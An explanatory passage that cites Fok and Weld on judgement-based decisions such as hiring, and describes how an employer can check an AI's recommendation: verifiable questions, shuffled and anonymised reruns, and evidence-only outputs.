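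Fok and Weld cite psychologists who distinguish problems that have a demonstrably right answer from matters of judgement, which don't. Choosing between good job applicants is mostly a matter of judgement. A year later, the employer will know how well the new employee has done, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done.

The employer can still ask about parts of the decision. They could ask, "Which applicants have managed a team for at least three years, and where is that in each CV?", and anyone could check the answer against the CVs. Asking "Why the first applicant rather than the second?" should produce specific differences, which the employer can check in the same way. They could also start a new conversation with the applications in a different order and the names removed. If the recommendation changes, the choice was too close or too arbitrary to rely on. If it stays the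 same, the order and names probably didn't decide it, but the recommendation could still be a bad one.

A user can also ask the AI not to make a recommendation. Fok and Weld describe systems that give evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the user. The employer would then have to decide, for example, whether two more years of experience matter more than a better reference.
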